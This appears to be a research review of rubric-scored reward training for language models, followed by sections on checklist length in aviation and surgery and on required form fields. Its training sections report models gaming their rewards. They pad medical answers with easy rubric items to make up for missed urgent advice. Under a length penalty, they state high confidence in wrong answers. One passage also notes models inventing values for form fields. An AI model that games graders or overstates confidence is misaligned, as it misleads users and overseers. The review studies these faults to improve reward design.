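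Repeated criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a whole. At the same dropout rate, this raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

The stronger judge still scored answers against a rubric, so these gains mainly concern the training grader's errors rather than excess content that no criterion forbids. Without dropout, every science answer reached the maximum length late in training. Yang and colleagues do not report answer lengths with dropout.

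## Training experiments that test whether length itself is the fault

Models trained on a coverage reward wrote longer and worse answers. If the extra length made the answers worse, a length penalty would be enough to fix the training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tests this by changing one part of the training at a time. It concludes that much of the damage comes from scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results, and that length is mostly a symptom.

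### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B three times on medical prompts from RubricHub with the usual coverage reward. They then used another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to score its answers to HealthBench questions for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage measured how well an answer met the rubric for that question. Appropriateness measured whether it met a separate set of physicians' criteria not used in training, such as stating an emergency referral clearly.

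Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. In a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

One user in the test set wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for the case. The first requires suitable urgency without alarm, and a referral that is not too wordy or indirect. The second requires the answer to ask for the missing information that decides whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give advice for each likely situation. The first criterion is partly about wordiness, so appropriateness depends partly on length.

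### How easy criteria make up for a missed decision

A coverage reward can give the same credit for a correct decision about urgency as for a reminder to drink fluids, which is much easier to write. A model that gets the decision wrong can therefore make up the lost points by meeting easier criteria, which the researchers call compensation.

Before any training, they checked whether the reward encouraged it by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it gained 7.3 points. Adding a needless high-risk test gained 0.3, and deleting the key advice lost 0.9. Both changes are within noise, since a paraphrase that kept the meaning gained 1.1. An answer that dropped the key advice and named one more item would therefore score higher.

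Adding correct and relevant material that no criterion required raised the score even more, by 22.7 points. Some of that material may have met other criteria, or the grader may have been lenient. Either way, the scoring favored longer responses even when the added content was substantive.

Mahmoud and colleagues attributed the same decline in quality to rubrics that leave out what an answer should avoid. The edits partly support this explanation, because the unnecessary test did not lower the score when no criterion forbade it. To test whether adding up the criteria also matters, the researchers kept the same criteria and changed only how they combined them.

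### Groups and failure clauses

Their method, ProRubric (short for protocol-level rubrics), uses a language model to sort the 20 to 30 criteria for each prompt into two to five groups. In medicine, the groups follow the phases of care, such as ruling out an emergency or deciding on tests. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Let qᵢ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 if not, and let wᵢ be the criterion's weight. For group k:

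group result sₖ = product of all qᵢ in the group

group weight Wₖ = sum of all |wᵢ| in the group

reward = Σ Wₖsₖ / Σ Wₖ

Suppose a rubric for the feverish baby has six equally weighted criteria. Three concern urgency: asking the baby's age, listing warning signs and saying when to go to hospital. The other three concern fluids, clothing and checking the temperature. If an otherwise complete answer doesn't say when to go to hospital, it loses 1/6 of the reward under a summed reward and 3/6 under the grouped reward. An answer that only asks the baby's age earns 1/6 under the summed reward and nothing under the grouped reward.

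Grouping reduces compensation but does not eliminate it, since an answer that fails the whole urgency group can still earn 3/6 for home care. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a stricter rule that sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead uses a graph of the dependencies between criteria.

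ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description ending with a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes an answer fail the group regardless of what else it contains. In the edit test, adding a needless test lowered the ProRubric score by 5.8 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 2.2, so even this reward is not very sensitive to the worst omission.

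Some failure clauses also require more text. In one training prompt, a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident asks what the cause could be. The rewritten rubric fails an answer on one group if it omits CT scans of both regions, and on another if it ends without a summary of the safety message. Training on such clauses still encourages long answers.

### What restored appropriateness

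The table gives the main results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, maximum length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
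| Sum, one general criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Two results are the best evidence that length was not the main fault. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but recovered only 1.1 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in training. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 points, about a third of the loss, while answers stayed above 10,000 characters.

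However, the all-or-nothing rule may not be what helped. In the "one overall score" version, the grader read the whole rubric and rated the answer from 1 to 10, and appropriateness rose as much as with ProRubric. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group also did about as well. None of the three rewards scores each criterion alone and adds up the results.

The added general criterion measured whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the user. Adding it recovered 8.2 points, whereas Ryu and colleagues gained little from adding two general criteria. The difference may be due to weight, since the one criterion here counted for as much as an average ProRubric group, or between a fifth and half of the combined weight of all the others. The researchers left it out of ProRubric because it measures nearly the same thing as the physician criteria.

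Length may still matter more than the researchers conclude. Answers in the halved-length run were still more than twice as long as the original model's, so that run does not show what happens at the original length. Other runs came closer to that length by penalising the model for departing from its original behaviour. With a strong penalty, the summed reward produced answers of 4,100 characters and an appropriateness of 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4. With a weaker penalty, ProRubric produced answers of 4,900 characters, an appropriateness of 48.0 and coverage of 30.5. In the study's full table of medical results for this model, every version with an appropriateness above 45 averaged fewer than 5,000 characters. These versions also changed less in other ways, so their higher appropriateness could be due to their length or to their closeness to the original.

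A simpler method, fine-tuning the model on answers selected for RubricHub as the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3, the highest score, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. A summed rubric can therefore be used to pick out good examples without causing the damage that appears when a model trains against the sum directly. However, fine-tuning lowered the model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points.

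### Where the judges disagree

The researchers also trained models on science, dialogue and writing prompts. Two judges, who saw no rubric, compared these models' answers with the original model's. The table shows the share of decided comparisons in which each judge preferred the original, and the change in a general appropriateness score. That score is based on four criteria that apply to any subject, one of which concerns repetition and unhelpful material.

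| Subject | Change in general appropriateness | Original preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Original preferred, GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges rated medical answers worse and writing better after training with the summed reward. In science they reached opposite conclusions. DeepSeek preferred the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 comparisons, although almost none of those answers passed its separate redundancy check. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek gave more weight to the completeness than to the extra length. GPT-5.6-luna did not, though it left nearly half of the comparisons undecided.

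The judges also disagree about ProRubric in medicine. DeepSeek preferred the original model in 33.1% of decided comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80.2%. ProRubric is clearly better than the summed reward on appropriateness, but whether it improved on the original model depends on the judge. DeepSeek's verdicts on single physician criteria matched those of physicians nearly as well as the average physician's did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is the maximum), but that test did not cover overall preferences.

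Grouping was also less effective in science. Science criteria usually require an actual step, such as deriving an energy threshold, so just naming a topic earned nothing even under the summed reward. Grouping the original criteria recovered about 3 of the 11.2 points lost, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

### Whether a length penalty creates a new fault

A length penalty can shorten answers as intended and still make them worse in a way nobody is measuring. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, May 2026) looks for this effect. The title refers to cases where correcting a reward for one bias, such as a preference for length, leads the model to exploit another.

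They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on general requests with a reward model that scores whole answers, and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100

They used three values of λ, with four training runs for each. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on TriviaQA, where a model has to write its own answer and state how confident it is.

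| Measure | Original model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

On the last measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With the largest penalty, the models answered 41% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, but their stated confidence averaged 84%. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline. The models did not become clearly more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user questioned it.

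Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, while the reward model gave confident wording higher scores. They did not test this explanation directly or count refusals. The experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The estimated fall in accuracy is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for the largest penalty, and the changes at λ = 4 could be due to chance.

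The experiment also differs from the medical one in that training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, which left little new excess to remove. It shows that penalising answers of ordinary length can do harm, but not that cutting an 11,000-character reply about a fever would.

### Why a correction can pass its test and still fail

Lamparth and colleagues give a simple mathematical case in which a reward adds up an answer's length, confidence and true quality. All three follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. If a developer removes length from the reward, the trained model's averages change by:

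change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β

change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / β

Here β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model, and the correlations are those among the original model's answers. If its longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5 between length and quality, the correction lowers quality by 0.5/β, while a correlation of −0.5 means it raises quality by that amount. The correction also raises confidence if longer answers tend to be less confident, as they might be if they contain more hedging.

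Developers often test a correction on a fixed collection of answers from other sources. In this example, that test gives the same result whether the correction will help or harm, because the collection does not show these correlations. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend testing the answers a model produces after the correction, and measuring confidence, flattery and correctness as well as length. They found that none of 30 published papers on correcting such biases reported enough information to rule out a new bias.

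They also tested a published correction that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. With all prompts pooled, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, which compete with each other in training, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. After the correction, some reward models that had favored long answers favored short ones.

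### What shortening can and cannot fix

Shortening can help when the right advice is present but hard to find. In one medical answer from the model trained on the summed reward, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters, and cutting some of the preceding text would help the reader. But shortening cannot add missing advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared ProRubric with the summed reward under the same 2,048-token limit, and ProRubric won 83% of the decided medical comparisons judged by DeepSeek, so what the models wrote within the limit mattered too.

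A length penalty can also rank models wrongly. As a rough illustration, OpenAI's HealthBench length adjustment would rank the original model above the one trained on the summed reward, which matches the physician criteria. But it would also rank the halved-length model about 13 points above ProRubric, although ProRubric's answers scored 9.7 points higher for appropriateness.

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses length more cautiously. Its training method first compares the answers to a prompt on quality alone. It then gives a bonus only to answers that are better than the group's average and shorter than the average length of those better answers. It does not penalize long answers.

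Adding the length bonus before comparing scores with the average can reverse a judgement about quality. Suppose four answers score 0.70, 0.66, 0.64 and 0.60, averaging 0.65. A bonus of 0.05 for the first answer raises the average to 0.6625. The second answer is now below average, so training makes it less likely even though its quality and length have not changed. When Weng and colleagues applied an existing length-control method to stored answers scored by a rubric-based judge, it reversed 18.6% of the judgements in this way.

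Qwen3-4B produced 32% fewer tokens when trained with the proposed method than when trained on quality alone, and its average score on three general benchmarks was almost the same (32.3 against 32.0). Models trained with two existing methods that shortened the output by a similar amount scored 29.2 and 29.1. When the quality score came from a summed rubric, the proposed method reduced output by 28% and the average benchmark score hardly changed.

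This is good evidence that a model can write less without losing the gains from training, provided that quality comes first. It does not show that the final answers became more concise, because the token counts include the reasoning before each answer. Weng and colleagues did not measure confidence or factual accuracy separately, so a fault like the one in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment could have gone unnoticed. If the quality score comes from a summed rubric, the bonus does not prevent compensation, because a short answer that misses the key decision can still count as above average.

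## What long checklists and forms cost the people who use them

People can skim a long-winded answer, but a pilot has to act on every line of a checklist, and a clerk has to fill in every required field before the software will accept a form. Extra items therefore add work as well as reading time, and people who find the work pointless look for ways around it.

### Long checklists on the flight deck

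In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a report for NASA, Degani and Wiener (1990) examined the checklists that airline pilots go through on every flight. They watched 42 crews on 72 flights from a spare cockpit seat, without telling the crews exactly what they were looking for, and interviewed 15 pilots from seven US airlines.

Airlines disagreed about the right checklist length even for the same aircraft. On the Boeing 757, one airline's checklist from engine start to just before take-off had 50 items, while another's had 13. They disagreed partly about automation. The aircraft's computer warns the crew about some wrong settings, and Boeing left those settings off its own checklist. Airlines that kept them argued that computers fail, and the take-off warning systems had failed before two recent crashes.

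Pilots may rush a long checklist or not use it at all. The argument for a long one is that a checklist exists to confirm that the aircraft is ready, so it should cover every setting that matters. Degani and Wiener add that a short list is hard to defend after an accident, and that an airline's lawyers will always want to include a doubtful item.

Their observations support the worry about rushing. Most airlines had pilots set the controls from memory and then use the checklist to confirm the settings. When the list was long, pilots tended to save time by setting some controls as they read it, so nobody checked those settings a second time. Several pilots also read out a batch of items together and got the answers back together.

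The more often pilots had to use a long checklist, the more it bothered them. One airline's DC-9 checklist had 81 items for engine start, taxiing and take-off, and crews on short routes may go through such a list up to ten times a day. Pilots at that airline were worried about poor checklist discipline. Long-haul pilots, who use the list once or twice a day and may soon be over an ocean, objected less to a long one.

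Short lists did not guarantee compliance either. At an airline that kept its lists very short, two of the six 757 crews that Degani watched skipped the in-flight checklists on one leg. Both legs were short final flights of the day, and the captain was not the one flying. Degani and Wiener think the list was also short enough to tempt crews to rely on memory.

Including an item on a checklist does not ensure that anyone checks it. Before a Delta Air Lines Boeing 727 crashed on take-off in Dallas, the crew read out the item for the wing flaps and gave the correct reply less than a second later, but the flaps were not set. Many of the pilots interviewed said they had at some point seen a wrong setting and called it out as correct because they expected it to be correct.

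Degani and Wiener also cite Swain and Guttman (1983), who studied nuclear power stations and estimated that an operator working through a written list would miss any given item about one time in 100, or three times in 1,000 if the list had a place to tick items off. At one in 100, and if omissions are independent, the chance of missing at least one item is 12% for a 13-item list and 39% for a 50-item list. The chance of missing a particular critical item, such as the flaps, is still one in 100 on either list unless length raises the omission rate for each item, which Swain and Guttman thought it might.

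Degani and Wiener recommend putting the most critical items first, since interruptions become more likely as a crew works down the list. They also suggest checking the flaps twice, because a late change of runway can require a different setting, but they warn that repeating many items could weaken attention to the whole list. A repeated item can therefore be worth keeping if its answer can change between the two checks.

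### Skipped items in surgery

Surgical teams use a checklist in three parts: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. *Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital* examined 302 completed or partly completed forms with 19 items each. Staff missed 633 of the 5,738 possible checks, or 11.0%. More than half of the missed checks were in the last part, and 18.2% were in the first.

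Staff most often missed the last item, a spoken review of the main concerns for the patient's recovery. It was missing from 87 forms, or 29%. The study also found that teams skipped the entire last part of the list in 19.2% of operations, or about 58 forms, which accounts for two-thirds of the missing reviews. Fatigue towards the end of a long list could explain this, but the timing may matter more than the number of preceding items, because by then the operation is over and people have other things to do.

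Compliance also varies widely between hospitals that use the same three-part format. Melekie and Getahun (2015), in *Compliance with Surgical Safety Checklist completion in the operating room*, found that teams at an Ethiopian hospital used the checklist in 112 of 282 operations. By contrast, *Impact of surgical checklist and its completion on complications and mortality* reports complete checklists for 98.8% of 5,145 urgent bowel operations. The most common reasons for the 62 incomplete ones were an absent team member (26 cases), which a shorter list would not have prevented, and an unstable patient (17). Forgetfulness accounted for six.

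High completion rates can mislead, because a ticked box doesn't prove that anyone did the check. Hospitals in Colorado reported that they routinely used the surgical safety checklist, but a statewide survey suggested that they used it inconsistently. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) therefore sent trained observers to watch the procedure in ten hospitals for their study, *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*.

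None of these surgical studies compared a short checklist with a long one, so they cannot show how many omissions were due to length, though they do show that other factors can cause many of them.

### Required fields that no longer apply

People who have no answer for a required field cannot skip it, so they enter something meaningless instead. *Learning-Based Relaxation of Completeness Requirements for Data Entry Forms* (Belgacem, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an energy company whose form for business customers requires a tax ID. The company later adds non-profit organisations to the list of company types, but some charities have no tax ID. A clerk opening an account for one of these charities has to type something like "@" to submit the form. Weeks later, staff notice problems in the customer reports and have to trace them back to the form.

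This example is invented, but the behaviour is common. Belgacem and colleagues found that more than half of the users of NCBI, a large platform for biomedical data, had entered meaningless values in required fields. They saw the same thing in data from a financial company.

If a user picks the first option in a drop-down menu just to move on, nobody can later distinguish that choice from a real answer, whereas a filler entry such as "@" is easy to recognise. Language models create the same problem when they invent a plausible value for a required field. Software that suggests entries based on past records may then repeat the error for other users.

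Deleting the tax ID field would not solve the company's problem, because most business customers have one. The field is necessary for some users and excess for others. A designer could write a rule that makes it optional for certain charities, but large systems have hundreds of fields and their rules go out of date. Belgacem and colleagues built a tool called LACQUER that learns such rules from past entries:

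1. It finds the meaningless values that users entered in required fields.
2. It learns which values in the other fields tend to go with them, such as "non-profit" and "charity".
3. When a new user has filled in part of the form, it estimates whether the next required field applies, and makes the field optional if the estimate is confident enough.

On two data sets, LACQUER could prevent 20% to 64% of the meaningless entries. When it classified a field as optional, it was right 72% to 91% of the time. The rest of the time, it would have let users skip a field they needed to fill in, so a cautious designer might use its suggestions to revise the form rather than let it change fields automatically.

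Rules about the total number of questions are less informative. *Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist*, a survey of staff at 138 hospitals in China, had fewer than 20 questions because, according to an earlier source, people abandon online surveys significantly more often beyond that point. The survey did not test this limit. The number of questions is also a rough measure of effort, since most people can answer twenty agree-or-disagree questions in a few minutes, but one required field for a tax ID can stop someone who doesn't have one.

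### Questions that became more specific and less clear

Individual questions can also grow too long. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (Adhikari, Weber and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote statements about trust in the US government for people to agree or disagree with, then played 50 imaginary respondents in a trial of the questionnaire. A model acting as reviewer read the interviews and proposed changes to ten statements, usually giving vagueness as the reason.

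For example, "Politicians prioritize the interests of the public over their own" became "Politicians prioritize public welfare and policy outcomes over personal or political gain". The new version is only slightly longer, but a respondent has to consider two aims and two kinds of gain.

Adhikari and colleagues asked 238 people in the US with relevant degrees, and 13 experts, to rate the original and revised statements. The raters scored each quality from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"), so a higher score is better for every quality except bias.

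| Quality | Participants, original | Participants, revised | Experts, original | Experts, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 3.16 | 2.86 | 3.61 | 2.95 |
| Specificity | 2.86 | 3.00 | 2.98 | 2.72 |
| Relevance | 3.62 | 3.58 | 4.17 | 3.94 |
| Bias | 3.50 | 3.48 | 2.83 | 3.13 |

The participants found the revised statements more specific but less clear, and the loss of clarity was about twice the gain in specificity. Their ratings of relevance and bias hardly changed. The experts rated the revised statements worse on all four qualities. Some complained that the new wording was too difficult for the general public or covered two things at once. One said the revision had changed the meaning so much that a "yes" to the original would become a "no".

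With only 13 experts, the exact differences are uncertain, and some participants seem to have chosen between statements based on their political views. Still, the experts preferred short wording, unlike the engineers who found wordy answers to hardware questions more readable. Readers may welcome extra explanation in an answer, but respondents have to interpret every word added to a question.

Added detail can also help. In a second study, the same procedure adapted a US questionnaire on climate change for South Africa. The model proposed changes to only five of the 30 questions, such as replacing a reference to Congress. The 118 South African participants rated the revised questions slightly clearer (3.97 against 3.87) and slightly less biased (2.51 against 2.58), although both differences could be due to chance. In side-by-side comparisons, most participants preferred the new wording for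 four of the five questions.

One of the revisions changed a question about how often people discuss global warming into one about "in-depth" discussions. The new wording is more specific, but it no longer covers a brief chat over dinner, so the added detail is useful only if the researcher wants to exclude such chats.

### A checklist built from users' complaints

A one-line prompt gives a model little information about what a checklist's users need. Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *From Feedback to Checklists*, instead based their checklist on comments by clinicians who use a commercial system that generates notes on patient visits. About 7,700 comments concerned the part of the note that gives the diagnosis and treatment plan. GPT-4o processed these in batches and generated 97 yes-or-no questions for checking the quality of a note.

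Zhou and colleagues then reduced the list in three stages:

1. They merged questions with very similar wording and dropped those that did not apply to every visit or required another part of the note. This left 50.
2. For each question, a model rewrote ten good notes so that they should fail it. The researchers dropped the question if the model acting as grader caught fewer than 70% of the failures. This left 40.
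3. They searched for the subset with the best balance of coverage, diversity and length, and chose 25.

In the last stage, coverage C is the share of comments that at least one question addresses, and diversity D is higher when the questions address different comments. For a list of k questions:

score = 0.5 × C + 0.5 × D − 0.0005 × k

If diversity stays the same, another question is worth adding when it raises coverage by more than 0.001, or about eight of the 7,700 comments. The formula therefore penalizes length only slightly.

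The table compares the result with a ten-question list that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any comments.

| Measure | Ten questions, no feedback | 25 questions, from feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of comments | 0.978 | 0.988 |
| Diversity | 0.897 | 0.917 |
| Accuracy in predicting ratings | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Fifteen more questions raised coverage by only one percentage point. By these figures, the ten-question list would have scored better if the penalty had been above 0.001 per question, twice the value Zhou and colleagues chose. Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on who uses the list. A language model can easily answer 25 questions about every note, while a busy doctor might prefer ten.

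The longer list was better at separating good notes from bad ones. The last row of the table shows how well the questions a comment touched on predicted whether the clinician gave the note one star or five. About 62% of these ratings were one star, so the shorter, ten-question list did no better than guessing one star every time. The longer list's advantage may come partly from having more questions. But it was also significantly related to experts' preferences between pairs of notes, which the short list was not, and it detected repeated sentences that the short list missed.

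The longer list probably did better on repetition because clinicians had complained about repetition, and four of the 25 questions concern repeated or extraneous text. Two of those four are near duplicates about whether the whole section is free of redundancy. The second stage also removed a question about unnecessary and speculative language because the grader could not apply it reliably. Keeping only the questions a model can check may therefore discard some that would discourage excess text.

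### When the longer list is worth its cost

Suppose the equipment-loan office wants a packing checklist for projectors that go to outside events. A perfect list would have ten items. A model writes two drafts. The short one has nine items, including one unneeded item, and omits two needed ones. The long one has 24 items, including all ten needed ones and 14 unneeded ones.

Let m be the average loss from an omitted item at each event, and e the average loss from an unneeded one. Leaving aside the time spent on needed items, the total loss is 2m + e with the short list and 14e with the long list. The long list is better if m is more than 6.5 times e.

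This example assumes that an omission wastes ten minutes on average, because a forgotten adapter causes no trouble at most events and a long delay at a few. The power cable, a needed item, is on both lists, and forgetting it wastes 500 minutes because the event has to be cancelled.

| Time per unneeded item | How often staff forget the cable | Cost of short list | Cost of long list |
|---|---|---|---|
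| 2 minutes | Never | 22 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 0.5 minutes | Never | 20.5 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 0.5 minutes | 1% with short list, 5% with long list | 25.5 minutes | 32 minutes |

In the first row, each unneeded item takes work, such as testing a spare lamp, and the short list is better. In the second, staff can dismiss an unneeded item at a glance, and the long list is only a third as burdensome. An engineer reviewing a list of possible hazards can often do this, and a high β in the F-beta score suits such cases.

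The third row adds the effect that worried Degani and Wiener. The unneeded items are still quick to dismiss, but they make staff more likely to overlook the cable, so the short list is again better. The long list is better only if staff using it forget the cable less than 3.7% of the time. To choose between the drafts, the office would have to find out how long each list takes and how often staff using it miss the most important item.

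The office can also avoid the choice by having the manager edit the long draft before anyone uses it. At one minute per item, removing the 14 unneeded items takes 14 minutes and is done only once. Staff then have a ten-item list with nothing missing. If they forget the cable 1% of the time, as with the short draft, the list takes an average of five minutes per event, so the time saved at the first event makes up for the editing.

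Editing the long list works only if the manager judges the items well. Each needed item cut by mistake adds ten minutes to every event, so after two such mistakes the edited list would be hardly better than the short draft. A manager who keeps every item that looks reasonable would leave staff with the long list.
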